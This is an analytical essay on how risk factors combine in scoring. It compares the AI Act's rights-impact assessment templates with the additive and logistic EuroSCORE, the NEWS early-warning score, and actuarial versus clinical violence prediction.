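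The model has four main parts. A hazard is a possible source of harm, exposure is what the hazard could damage, vulnerability is whatever makes people more susceptible to harm, and response is anything that reduces the risk. These parts should be considered together. A flood, for example, does little damage in an empty valley but much more in a crowded one with weak houses and no warning system.

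Ferrigno and colleagues apply the model to an AI system that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime.

| Part of the model | In the example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system is opaque, and its training data is poor or misused |
| Exposure | Equality, transparency, the right to a defence, and the principle that punishment depends on guilt |
| Vulnerability | Ethnicity, economic conditions and education |
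| Response | Measures in how the system is governed or deployed |
| Outside conditions | Unclear rules on who is liable for harm, for example |

They note that the hazards can compound and lead to discrimination. For example, training data might exaggerate the risk posed by people from heavily policed districts. A defence lawyer can find and challenge this error if the system is transparent, but the error is likely to survive if the system is opaque. Bad data therefore does more damage in an opaque system.

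The assessor then judges the size of the risk. Likelihood depends on the hazards and on how well the responses counter them. Severity depends on the intensity of the hazards, what is exposed, and how vulnerable the people are. In the example, a regular audit of the training data would make discrimination less likely, and a defendant's poverty would make its effects more severe.

This division could hide an important interaction. The model puts responses under likelihood and vulnerability under severity, but some responses work only for people who are not vulnerable. For example, a right to challenge the score helps mainly defendants who can pay for an expert. An assessor who followed the model closely could count this right as lowering the likelihood of harm for everyone, then count poverty separately under severity. To avoid this, the assessor would have to describe wealthy and poor defendants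 in separate scenarios.

The last step is to weigh the risk against the system's benefits. The system may be acceptable despite the risk if the benefits are much greater, and may not be if the harms are much greater. The assessor decides close cases. This step also allows compensation again, since a large benefit to the courts could outweigh serious harm to a few defendants. The profiling rule in the AI Act doesn't allow such a trade-off when a provider classifies a system.

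Another example in the same work compares three ways for a university to use AI in awarding scholarships.

| Scenario | Rights it promotes | Rights it sets back |
|---|---|---|
| Students consent, and the system stores little data | Privacy, non-discrimination, dignity | None listed |
| No consent, but the system is transparent and selects by income | Social assistance | Privacy |
| No consent, but the system is transparent and selects by academic record | Merit | Privacy |

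The university assesses each arrangement as a whole, much as security experts did for CVSS 4.0, so the method could represent any interaction, but these three scenarios don't establish one. Both scenarios without consent harm privacy, which would also happen if consent had the same effect in every scenario. The university would need to consider consent combined with each way of selecting students to find out whether its effect depends on how students are selected. Four yes/no features would produce 16 scenarios, so assessors have to choose which ones to examine and can miss an important one.

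Ferrigno and colleagues present the framework as a foundation and leave a formal model and algorithms to future work. The recidivism example illustrates the categories but includes no measured risks, so it can't show that a scenario-based assessment predicts harm better than a sum.

### The costs of using judgment

Assessors who write an argument from the same facts may reach different conclusions, whereas those who add up the same answers get the same total. If two assessors working separately each had a 60% chance of noticing a particular dangerous combination, they would both notice it or both miss it 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If a direct question raised each assessor's chance of noticing to 90%, they would agree 82% of the time.

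But assessors can agree because they both missed the same thing, which would happen every time with a checklist that left out the combination and had no room for comments. Point scores are also less consistent than they look, because assessors can disagree about whether an impact is "moderate" or "high" before they add up the points.

Written assessments are harder to compare, too. A regulator with 500 assessments and enough staff to inspect 20 systems can't easily sort them by risk. Ratings for each right help a little, but the regulator still has to decide explicitly whether serious harm to privacy is worse than moderate harm to both equality and health. A total score also depends on that choice, but it is hidden in the weights.

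Judgment also gives people more room to reach the answer they want. Under the AI Act, the provider decides whether its own system is exempt and saves a lot of work if it is. It must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but removed two items from the information that providers must register. Deployers also carry out their own Article 27 assessments, and a deployer that has already paid for a system has a reason to find its risks acceptable. The same incentive affects answers on a scored form, but outsiders can at least see which answers produced the total.

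### Whether assessors look for interactions

There is little evidence on how well people use these templates, and none can come from compliance with Article 27 until December 2027, when deployers have to start complying. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) describes a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights based on interviews with developers, vendors and users of AI in areas such as education, policing and public benefits. Interviews can show how people approach an assessment and what they find difficult, but not how many dangerous combinations they overlooked.

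The Dutch template has a longer record. In 2024, researchers at Utrecht University published lessons from 15 assessments at Dutch public bodies. Such lessons help improve the process, but measuring its consistency requires several teams to assess the same system.

A better test would give teams the same description of a system, with the parts of a dangerous combination on different pages. Some teams would use a point-sum form, some a written template, and some a written template with a direct question about combinations. Researchers could then count how many teams in each group found the problem and how many raised false alarms about a harmless system. Until someone runs such a test, the case for written templates is that they give assessors room to describe an interaction, though assessors may still miss it.

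## What comparisons of scoring methods in medicine found

Hospitals record which patients die, so medical researchers can compare a risk score's predictions with what happened. In heart surgery, they have also built two kinds of score from the same patients and risk factors, so any difference between the scores comes from how each combines the factors.

EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, began with a survey of hospitals in eight countries in late 1995. The hospitals recorded 97 possible risk factors for each adult who had heart surgery, and whether the patient died within 30 days or before going home (Roques, Nashef and colleagues, 1999, *Risk factors and outcome in European cardiac surgery*). The team dropped four hospitals whose records were not accurate or complete enough, which left 19,030 patients, of whom 4.8% had died.

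### One set of patients, two scores

In *European system for cardiac operative risk evaluation (EuroSCORE)* (1999), Nashef, Roques and colleagues used this database to make a score that adds up points for 17 risk factors. Being female adds one point, each five years of age over 60 adds one, and previous heart surgery adds three. Doctors read the total as a percentage risk of death, so five points means a risk of about 5%. Patients with six points or more count as high-risk.

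The designers took the points from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes/no outcome. In *The logistic EuroSCORE*, Roques, Michel and colleagues (2003) published the full equation so that hospitals with computers could use it instead of the points. Each factor has a coefficient, and the calculation has two steps:

L = −4.790 + the coefficients of all the factors present

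risk = e^L ÷ (1 + e^L)

where e is about 2.718. The first step is a sum. The second turns the sum into a risk along a curve, which is the logarithm method described earlier applied to odds. Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so a 20% risk is odds of 0.25. Adding a coefficient of 1.1 to L multiplies the odds by e^1.1, or about 3. Working with odds keeps the risk below 100% however many factors a patient has.

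The table applies both scores to a man under 60 having bypass surgery. The equation's age term adds 0.067 to L for every patient under 60.

| Risk factors present | Points | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Risk from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 0.88% |
| Previous heart surgery | 3 | 1.003 | 2.7 | 2.37% |
| Very poor heart function | 3 | 1.094 | 3.0 | 2.59% |
| Critical condition before surgery | 3 | 0.906 | 2.5 | 2.15% |
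| Active endocarditis (infection of the heart's lining) | 3 | 1.101 | 3.0 | 2.60% |
| All four | 12 | 4.104 | 61 | 35.0% |

Each factor alone adds 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points to the baseline risk. The sum of the baseline and the four increases is about 7%, but the equation gives 35%.

The equation has no interaction terms, meaning coefficients that apply only when two particular factors occur together. The extra risk comes entirely from the curve. Endocarditis triples the odds for every patient, which raises the risk from 0.9% to 2.6% for a patient with no other problems and from 15% to 35% for one who already has the other three. An analyst would therefore report a large interaction on the additive scale but none on the odds scale.

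A real patient with endocarditis would probably be having a valve replaced, which counts as another risk factor. His score would then be 14 points, and the equation would give 48%.

The point-sum score gives the patient with four factors a 12% risk, well below 35% but well above 7%. The designers had to assign a factor the same three points for every patient, which is too many when it adds less than two percentage points to a healthy patient's risk and far too few when it adds 20 to a very sick patient's.

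The points keep most of the information in the equation. Five years of age over 60 add 0.333 to L and earn one point, and the other factors earn one point for every 0.27 to 0.49 they add to L. If each point is counted as 0.333, the equation's curve can convert point totals into risks.

| Total points | Risk if read as a percentage | Risk if converted with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9% |
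| 3 | 3% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 6% | 6.2% |
| 9 | 9% | 15% |
| 12 | 12% | 33% |

The two readings agree at about six points. Below that, the plain percentage is slightly too high for most patients with at least one point, and above it the percentage is increasingly too low. A surgeon with the last column printed on a card could have kept the simple points and read off 33% for this patient, close to the equation's 35%.

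### Equal ranking, different sizes

*Logistic or additive EuroSCORE for high-risk patients?* (Michel, Roques and Nashef, 2003) compared the two versions of the score on 14,799 patients from the original database. The AUCs were 0.783 and 0.785, so the versions ranked patients almost equally well. They differed in the 4,293 patients with six points or more.

| High-risk patients | Rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
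| Predicted by the additive score | 7.83% | 336 |
| Predicted by the logistic equation | 11.23% | 482 |
| Observed | 11.18% | 480 |

This test favoured the equation, because the team had fitted it to most of the same patients. *Logistic versus additive EuroSCORE* compares the equation with the additive score in a separate group. The equation's predictions agreed well with the actual deaths at every level of risk, while the additive score predicted too many deaths among medium-risk patients and too few among those at very high risk, as in the table of converted points.

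The original validation did not reveal the problem. Nashef and colleagues reported in 1999 that expected and observed deaths matched in all three risk groups. But their expected death rate for patients with three to five points was about 2.9%, and totals between 3 and 5 cannot average less than 3. Their expected rate for the high-risk group was about 11%, not 7.83%. These rates apparently came from the regression behind the points, so the validation did not test the score that surgeons would add up at the bedside.

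The error matters because the designers built EuroSCORE to compare hospitals. Suppose a hospital operates only on high-risk patients and gets exactly average results for them. It would appear, by the additive score, to have 43% more deaths than it should (11.18 ÷ 7.83). Nashef and colleagues wanted to prevent this kind of unfairness because it can discourage surgeons from operating on the sickest patients, who may have the most to gain.

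Adding up points did not worsen the sorting of patients into low, medium and high risk, because anyone with six points is in the top group whichever way the risk is calculated. The calculation can matter when the cut-off is a percentage. The patient with four factors has a risk of 12% by one version and 35% by the other, so the choice of version determines whether that patient is above a 20% cut-off.

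### When the data go out of date

The equation's advantage did not last. *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012) tested both older versions on 22,381 patients who had surgery in 2010 at 154 hospitals in 43 countries.

| | AUC | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive score | 0.7894 | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Logistic equation | 0.7896 | 7.57% | 3.9% |

Fifteen years after the first survey, the additive score and the equation both still ranked patients well, with no difference between them. Both predicted too many deaths, and the equation was further off. The EuroSCORE project's own short history attributes the overprediction to surgery becoming safer, partly because hospitals had begun to measure their results. The additive score probably came closer because its low predictions for very sick patients cancelled part of the general overprediction. Comparing only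 the predicted and actual overall death rates in 2010 would therefore have favored the additive score, despite its worse design.

The overprediction was worst among patients with high scores, where it could do the most harm. In *The European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation (EuroSCORE) is not appropriate*, Kalavrouziotis, Li and colleagues (2009) studied 1,421 patients who had an aortic valve replaced at a Canadian hospital between 1995 and 2005. Doctors elsewhere were treating a logistic EuroSCORE above 20% as a sign that a patient was too ill for open surgery and should get a new valve through a catheter instead. At this hospital, 237 patients with scores above 20% had open surgery. The equation predicted that 38.7% of them would die, but 11.4% did. More than half were alive five years later.

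Old data can explain only part of that gap. The hospital's operations in the study began in 1995, the year of the EuroSCORE survey. If surgery had simply become safer for everyone, the odds of death should have fallen by about the same factor in all patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20% or less, the equation predicted that 7.1% would die and 3.2% did, so the odds of death were about 0.43 times those predicted. The same reduction would lower the 38.7% predicted for the higher-risk patients to roughly 21%, still almost twice the observed rate. This is a rough calculation, since the results for the lower-risk patients were uncertain and all the figures come from one hospital.

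The rest could have several causes. Nearly two-thirds of the patients in the original survey had only bypass surgery, so the coefficients may not suit valve patients. Surgeons may also have chosen the fitter patients among those with high scores. The form of the equation could contribute too, because each factor always multiplies the odds by the same amount, whatever else is wrong with the patient. If two factors partly reflect the same illness, multiplying them counts some of the danger twice. A logistic equation can therefore overestimate the risk for patients with many problems, whereas a sum read as a percentage tends to underestimate it.

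EuroSCORE II, which replaced both versions, is a logistic equation with new coefficients and a few new factors. For the patient with the four risk factors, it gives a predicted risk of about 16% if his heart function falls in the new "poor" category. Switching from points to an equation had raised his predicted risk from 12% to 35%, and new data then cut it by more than half. The form still matters in the new model, because adding his four separate increases to the new baseline would give only 3.5%.

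These two kinds of error need different corrections. Nashef and colleagues advise a hospital to divide its actual deaths by the deaths EuroSCORE II predicts and multiply each patient's predicted risk by the result. If a hospital has half the predicted deaths, a treatment meant for patients with a risk above 20% should start at a predicted risk of 40%. This works well when the predictions are wrong by the same proportion for everyone, as they might be after a general improvement in surgery. It can't correct the additive score, because that score's predictions were about 30% too low for the high-risk group in 1995 but not too low for the medium-risk group.

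### Patients at the very top of the scale

EuroSCORE II has been least reliable for the sickest patients, often predicting too few deaths among them. In *In search of the ideal risk-scoring system for very high-risk cardiac surgical patients*, Ranucci, Di Dedda and colleagues (2016) selected 105 patients at an Italian hospital whose predicted risk of death was above 25% on either EuroSCORE II or ACEF, a simpler score based on age, kidney function and heart function. EuroSCORE II predicted that 16.5% would die and ACEF predicted 36.2%. In fact, 27 patients (26%) died.

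EuroSCORE II still ranked these patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75, whereas ACEF did little better than guessing, at 0.52. EuroSCORE II's prediction was too low partly because it covers only deaths in hospital, while Ranucci and colleagues also counted patients who died at home within 30 days. They say including those deaths raises the rate by about 15%, which would lift the prediction to about 19%. They also point out that the data used to build EuroSCORE II included very few patients this ill, so its highest predictions are based on little evidence.

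Emergency surgery may also be much more dangerous for patients who are already very sick, which would be a real interaction. In EuroSCORE II, emergency surgery doubles the odds of death, but among the 105 very sick patients it multiplied them by 18. Only seven of these patients had emergency surgery, five of whom died, and the plausible range for the multiplier is 2.9 to 114. Ranucci and colleagues built a second score for such patients, using emergency surgery, kidney function, high blood pressure in the lungs and anaemia. It reached an AUC of 0.82, but they tested it on the same 105 patients they used to build it, which makes almost any new score look good.

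*Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* (Iacobescu, Lunguleac and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from other hospitals in which EuroSCORE II predicted too few deaths and others in which it predicted too many. In recent studies, EuroSCORE II has an AUC of about 0.8, close to that of the 1999 points version. The three versions released over 13 years differ greatly in the risks they predict but rank patients similarly.

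### Looking for particular interactions

The logistic equation treats every combination of factors alike, so a designer who suspects that two factors are especially dangerous together has to add a term for that pair. Nashef and colleagues looked for such pairs in 1999, but none appears in the published score. To be included, a pair had to be statistically significant, medically relevant and present in at least 1% of patients.

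The last condition excludes most rare combinations from testing. The survey had 202 valve patients with active endocarditis, about 1.1% of the database, so a pair that included endocarditis could qualify only if nearly all of those patients also had the other factor. The rule is sensible because an estimate based on very few patients would be mostly noise. But because of it, the absence of interaction terms is little evidence of whether rare combinations are dangerous.

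When Nashef presented EuroSCORE II at a conference, an audience member from Rotterdam asked about interactions, suggesting that the effect of being female might depend on age. Nashef replied that the team had looked for as many as it could, and that regression finds only the interactions that someone thinks to test. One that Nashef singled out was between age and kidney function. It has no term of its own in the final equation, but it comes in through the definition of a risk factor. Nashef and colleagues measure kidney function by creatinine clearance:

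clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

with a reduction of 15% for women. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. A 70 kg man with a level of 1.3 mg/dL has a clearance of 67 if he is 50 years old and 41 if he is 85. The first counts as moderately impaired, with a coefficient of 0.30, and the second as severely impaired, with a coefficient of 0.86. The same blood test therefore raises the older man's risk more. Doctors already knew how age changes the meaning of that test, so the designers could build the interaction into a single factor and go on adding as before.

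A tuberculosis score gives a more direct test. Bastos, Osório and colleagues (2016), in *A Prediction Rule to Stratify Mortality Risk of Patients with Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, studied 681 patients at a Portuguese hospital, 121 of whom died within six months. They tested eight interactions that made medical sense and found six. Including them made the model more complicated but did not improve its predictions, so the final score has five factors and no interactions. It still separates patients well, with death rates of 2.9% in the low-risk group, 22.9% in the moderate-risk group and 53.9% in the high-risk group.

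This is good evidence that a sum can be enough to sort tuberculosis patients into three groups. It is weaker evidence that the interactions are unimportant, because 121 deaths are few for estimating the effects of eight combinations. A logistic model also already multiplies the odds, so the six interactions were departures from multiplication. Including interactions would have had more room to improve a score that simply added percentages.

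### The cost of rounding to points

Bastos and colleagues converted the tuberculosis score's coefficients into whole points by dividing each one by the smallest, 0.600, and rounding the result.

| Risk factor | Coefficient | Divided by 0.600 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 1.543 | 2.57 | 3 |
| Age 50 or over | 1.050 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Both lungs affected | 0.899 | 1.498 | 1 |
| Another serious illness | 0.813 | 1.36 | 1 |
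| Anaemia | 0.600 | 1.00 | 1 |

A patient with only respiratory failure and a patient with the last three problems in the table both get three points, but the second patient's coefficients add up to 2.31 and their odds of death are more than twice as high. Affected lungs would have earned two points if their coefficient had been 0.901 instead of 0.899.

Such errors mostly cancel out across a large group. In *A clinical score to predict recovery in end-stage kidney disease*, Shah, Ng and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy rounding lost in 22,922 American dialysis patients. They doubled each coefficient and rounded it, so a factor with a coefficient of 0.24 got no points and one with 0.26 got one point. This removed half of the 18 factors from the score for recovery within 90 days, and the AUC fell from 0.712 to 0.699. For recovery within a year, it fell from 0.706 to 0.693. Each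 drop is about 6% of the original model's improvement over guessing.

Nikolić, Ninković and colleagues (2026) rounded even more coarsely in *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score for deep vein thrombosis*. Their score for predicting blood clots after hip surgery has 12 factors, each worth one or two points. In 412 later patients at the same hospital, the AUC was 0.82 for the full equation and 0.81 for the points, but with so few patients, this difference could be due to chance.

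Crude weights therefore do little harm to ranking, as Dawes had argued, and the dialysis score shows how to avoid EuroSCORE's errors in the size of the risk. Shah and colleagues publish the share of patients who recovered at each total (26% at 8 points, 52% at 10 and 88% at 12), so doctors don't have to read the total itself as a percentage. Doctors only add whole numbers, and the table accounts for the nonlinear relation between the total and the chance of recovery.

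### Letting a computer find the interactions

Machine-learning methods such as neural networks and random forests can fit interactions that nobody specified in advance. If interactions mattered greatly for ranking patients, these methods should outperform logistic regression given the same risk factors.

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) covers 71 studies that used both methods. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in discrimination was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, for example because of flaws in how the researchers had tested the models, machine learning did better on average, by about as much as the difference between an AUC of 0.80 and one of 0.85.

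Newer work on heart surgery is more favourable to machine learning. Iacobescu and colleagues conclude that it predicts deaths better than the standard scores while using the same risk factors, and they call this the largest advance in the field. They also say that nobody has yet validated these models on outside patients, the test that revealed weaknesses in every version of EuroSCORE. In *Cardiac surgery risk prediction using ensemble machine learning to incorporate legacy risk scores*, Dong (2023) reports that combinations of machine-learning models did significantly better than a combination of updated older models. That is a fairer comparison than one with a score from 1995, which may do worse simply because it is out of date.

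A random forest could predict better than the regression from the same factors even if interactions were not responsible, because it can also learn a curve in a single factor. For example, it can learn that risk rises slowly with age until 75 and then quickly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to let the regression fit such curves too and then check whether the forest still predicted better.

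Similar AUCs do not prove that interactions are absent. The two original versions of EuroSCORE had almost identical AUCs, but their predictions for high-risk patients differed by 146 deaths. In the review by Christodoulou and colleagues, 79% of studies had not checked calibration, so most of this research could not have detected such an error.

### One alarming reading

Some medical scores add up points but also have a rule that can override the total. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012, to spot patients who are getting worse. Nurses give 0 to 3 points for each of six measurements, including breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, and add two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review by a doctor or another trained clinician, and 7 triggers an emergency response.

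A patient who is breathing 25 times a minute gets 3 points. If everything else is normal, the total is 3, which is too low to trigger an urgent review. The score therefore has a second rule that triggers an urgent review when any single measurement gets 3 points, so that normal readings can't offset a very abnormal one.

Jarvis and colleagues (2015) tested this trigger on hospital records in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores for a single vital signs parameter for discriminating the risk of adverse outcomes*. Patients whose total of 3 came from one extreme reading had about a quarter of the odds of a serious outcome in the next 24 hours as patients with a total of 5. Patients with a total of 4 that included an extreme reading had about half the odds. Using the trigger as well as the total would have given doctors 40% more work and raised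 detected serious outcomes from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or roughly one more every 11 days.

On these figures, the total predicted danger better than the trigger did. But the trigger found some patients whom the total missed, and a missed patient may die. Hospital records may also understate the trigger's value. If a nurse calls a doctor because of one alarming reading and the doctor prevents a cardiac arrest, the records show an alarm with no bad outcome. The Royal College kept the trigger when it revised the score in 2017.

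Extra reviews take up doctors' time, and staff who get too many of them learn to ignore alarms. Whether one more detection every 11 days is worth 40% more work depends on how many doctors the hospital has and what else they would be doing. An agency adding an override to an AI assessment would face the same trade-off, and would need to know how often the override flags harmless systems. The trigger also deals only with compensation, because it responds to a single extreme value but not to two moderate readings that are dangerous together.

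### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI harm. If the factors behind an AI system's harm multiply, a checklist that assumes risk rises linearly with the total score will understate the danger most for the systems with the most serious answers, as EuroSCORE's points did for the sickest patients.

The evidence for EuroSCORE's weights does not support the weights in Canada's form. EuroSCORE gives endocarditis three points because of how many patients with it died, while Canada's form gave four points for linking a system to other IT systems because officials judged the question to be that significant. EuroSCORE's points ranked patients well for 15 years, but that record is evidence only for weights derived from counted deaths, of which Roques and colleagues had more than 900. Dawes's argument for weights chosen by judgment applies only to ranking cases, not to estimating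 the size of the risk.

Researchers found the errors in the additive score and the equation by comparing predicted death rates with observed ones. The additive score predicted 7.83% when the observed rate was 11.18%, and the equation predicted 38.7% when the observed rate was 11.4%. AI assessments have no comparable record of outcomes, so an error of the same size could go unnoticed for years. Finding one would not take a database as large as EuroSCORE's. If each assessment predicted a rate of harm and someone later checked whether the harm had occurred, about 560 high-risk cases would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 7.83% and 11.18%, by the usual statistical formula.

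## What research on violence and reoffending found about formulas and judgment

An expert given the same answers as a formula might notice a dangerous combination that the formula leaves out. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1950s, and much of their evidence comes from predictions of whether psychiatric patients will be violent or offenders will commit new crimes. Hospitals, courts and parole boards need such predictions, and researchers can later check them against arrests, hospital records and interviews.

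Some early results cast doubt on experts' predictions of violence. In 1966, after a US Supreme Court ruling, New York moved 967 patients from maximum-security hospitals to ordinary ones. Two psychiatrists had certified each patient as mentally ill and dangerous. In *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, Steadman (2000) recalls following these patients and finding about four who were not assaultive for every one who was.

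### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued for actuarial methods, in which a fixed rule alone turns the answers into the result. In a 1954 book, he reviewed studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, and the formulas usually did at least as well. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in 1989, when there were nearly 100 such comparisons.

Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, agrees that simple formulas usually beat clinicians at predicting violence, but argues that clinicians do better than their reputation. In one study, 35% of the 49 offenders whom clinicians judged dangerous were violent in the next five years, compared with 8% of the 386 they judged safe. The clinicians could tell the two groups apart, but most of their predictions of violence were wrong because few of the offenders were violent. Across four studies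 of long-term predictions, Mossman estimates an average AUC of 0.67 for clinicians.

Meehl allowed one exception to the rule of trusting the formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. The broken leg is an extreme case of interaction, because it cancels the effect of everything else that makes the man likely to go. The formula leaves it out because too few people in the past data had broken legs.

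Observers tend to find too many exceptions to a formula. Suppose the formula predicts that 100 people will go to the cinema. Two of them have broken legs and stay at home. Ten others look tired, but eight of those go anyway. One observer overrides the prediction only for the people with broken legs and corrects two mistakes. A second observer also overrides it for the tired people, which corrects two more mistakes but makes eight new ones. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians who are free to override a formula behave like the second observer.

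If missing a dangerous person and raising a false alarm are equally bad, overriding the formula helps only when it would have been wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If missing a dangerous person is worse, overrides that raise someone's risk level can help even when the formula would have been wrong in fewer than half of those cases.

### Judgment after a checklist

Structured professional judgment is a compromise between a formula and unstructured judgment. The assessor rates a fixed list of factors, then reaches an overall judgment without a formula. One well-known example is the HCR-20. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada developed it by choosing the 20 factors that earlier studies had most often and most strongly linked to violence. The assessor rates each factor 0, 1 or 2, so the total can range from 0 to 40.

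Researchers often study that total, but the HCR-20's designers doubted that anyone should use cut-offs on it to make final judgments about patients. Two people with 12 points can present different dangers. One may have 12 mild, unrelated problems. The other may have six serious problems that make each other worse. For example, he may drink heavily, which leads him to stop taking his medication and become paranoid about a neighbour. A human assessor can consider how the problems are connected, as well as facts that are not on the list. The written templates for AI assessment also rely on assessors to do this.

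### Trees that represent combinations

Other researchers wanted to keep the fixed rule but make it account for combinations of factors. Steadman, Silver and colleagues (2000), in *A classification tree approach to the development of actuarial violence risk assessment tools*, objected to main-effects regression, which gives each factor the same weight for everybody. They argued that clinicians instead judge the importance of one fact in light of others. They proposed a classification tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines what the clinician asks next.

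The data came from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed 939 patients for 20 weeks after they left psychiatric hospitals in three American cities. The researchers combined official records with interviews of the patients and of people who knew them well, and found that 18.7% of the patients had been violent during that time.

To build a tree, a computer tests every risk factor and splits the patients by the one most strongly related to violence. It then repeats the search within each group. The researchers labelled a final group high-risk if more than 37% of its members had been violent, about twice the average, and low-risk if fewer than 9% had, about half the average. They pooled the patients who fell in between, grew a new tree for them, and repeated this until they could label no more groups.

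*Developing a clinically useful actuarial tool for assessing violence risk* (Monahan, Steadman and colleagues, 2000) describes a version by the same team with 106 factors that hospitals could easily collect. One of its branches looks like this.

| Arrested for a violent crime? | Recent violent fantasies? | Schizophrenia? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not asked | High risk, 53% violent |
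| Yes | No | Yes | Low risk, 7% violent |
| Yes | No | No | More information needed |

Schizophrenia lowers the risk here because the comparison group is other psychiatric patients, many of whom had drug problems or personality disorders, not the general public.

A tree represents an interaction by multiplying answers. If a, f and s are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" on the three questions, the first two rows contribute

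53% × a × f + 7% × a × (1 − f) × s

to a patient's predicted risk. The diagnosis counts only for patients who have been arrested for violence and have no violent fantasies. In a main-effects sum, it would subtract the same number of points for everyone.

However, the branch does not prove that the factors interact. The published rates imply that the group with violent fantasies had 74 members, and the researchers did not allow any group smaller than 50. Splitting those patients by diagnosis would have left at least one group too small, so the computer could not have done it even if schizophrenia lowered their risk by exactly as much as it did for everyone else. Diagnosis may be missing from this branch because there were too few patients to split, rather than because it didn't affect their risk.

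The tree sorted the patients as follows.

| Label | Patients | Later violent | Share violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 478 | 22 | 5% |
| Unclassified | 257 | 62 | 24% |
| High risk | 204 | 92 | 45% |

It put 73% of the patients into the low or high group, with an AUC of 0.80. The earlier tree, which could use all 134 factors in the study, classified 77% and had an AUC of 0.82. Leaving some people unclassified is sensible, but most AI checklists don't allow it. A form with a single cut-off puts every borderline system on one side or the other, even when the evidence is too weak to support either choice.

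### How the trees did with new patients

All of these figures describe how well the trees fitted the patients used to build them. Even for those patients, the two trees' classifications had a correlation of only 0.52, although their AUCs were almost the same. The team took this to mean that each tree had captured a different set of real interactions, but each may instead have captured some chance patterns.

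The team then built ten trees, each starting from a different factor, and combined them. Five trees were enough to reach an AUC of 0.88. The combined trees became a commercial program that assigns patients to one of five groups, with risks of violence from 1% to 76%. *The Classification of Violence Risk (2006)* describes the program and reports the developers' first test of it on new patients.

| Group | Expected to be violent | Observed, original definition | Observed, wider definition |
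|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| High risk | 64% | 35% | 49% |

The groups still had clearly different rates of violence, so the program could rank patients. But its risk estimates for the lowest and highest groups were far off. Nine percent of patients in the group with a predicted risk of 1% were violent.

Bokhari and Hubert (2018), in *The Lack of Cross-Validation Can Lead to Inflated Results and Spurious Conclusions*, collected five validation studies of the program. Its AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 in these studies, compared with 0.88 in the original sample. In one British study, the program labeled none of the patients who went on to be violent as high-risk.

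Bokhari and Hubert also returned to the MacArthur data to find out what had gone wrong. They used cross-validation, which tests a model on patients left out when building it. A tree that could keep splitting until its groups were tiny misclassified only eight of the 939 patients it was built on, but it got 29.6% wrong in cross-validation. Predicting that no patient would be violent would have been wrong only 18.7% of the time.

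A tree with a minimum group size of 48 did much better, with an error of 17.9%, but even this tree contains a suspicious combination. Its high-risk group consists of patients with psychopathic traits, few mental health professionals among the people they know, and little sense of having been forced into hospital. On its own, the feeling of being forced had almost no correlation with violence (0.03). It could still matter in combination with the other two factors, and trees should find such patterns. But when Bokhari and Hubert built a random forest, which combines many trees grown from different samples of patients, they dropped this factor because it did not improve the predictions.

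The final random forest had an AUC of 0.75, and logistic regression did slightly better. The forest could fit thousands of combinations of factors, while the regression had one weight per factor, so looking for combinations didn't improve prediction here. The forest also wasn't much use for decisions. When both kinds of mistake were counted as equally bad, it labelled 33 patients violent, 17 of them correctly, and missed 159 violent patients.

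An earlier study, *A Comparison of Actuarial Methods for Identifying Repetitively Violent Patients* (Gardner, Lidz and colleagues, 1996), had a similar result with 784 patients from a psychiatric emergency room. Its tree model appears to contain a striking interaction between hostility and age. Among patients who reported a lot of hostility, those under 18 averaged 2.75 violent incidents a month, while older patients averaged 0.35. However, the high-risk group had only 31 patients.

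At the strictest cut-off, the tree identified 7.7% of the patients who became violent and correctly cleared 99.2% of the others, while a regression equation identified 9.3% and cleared 99.1%. At two lower cut-offs, the two methods flagged groups that were about equally violent. Gardner and colleagues still saw a use for the tree, because clinicians can answer a few yes/no questions without calculations.

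Some evidence favours trees. Silver, Smith and Banks (2000), in *Constructing Actuarial Devices for Predicting Recidivism*, tried the repeated-tree method on a large set of reoffending data, including cases held back for testing, and it outperformed more traditional methods. Silver and Banks had helped develop the method, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The dataset's size may explain the better result, since real combinations are hard to distinguish from coincidences when a branch contains too few people.

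The regressions in these comparisons multiplied odds or rates of violence rather than simply adding, much as EuroSCORE's equation multiplies odds. If a regression predicted as well as a tree, that suggests only that combinations of factors added little beyond what multiplication already covers.

### Whether the final judgment improves on the total

The newest large comparison supports Meehl's side against unstructured judgment, in which the expert decides what to consider and how to weigh it. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments. Total scores from assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did. The result held across populations and settings, and after allowing for weaknesses in the studies.

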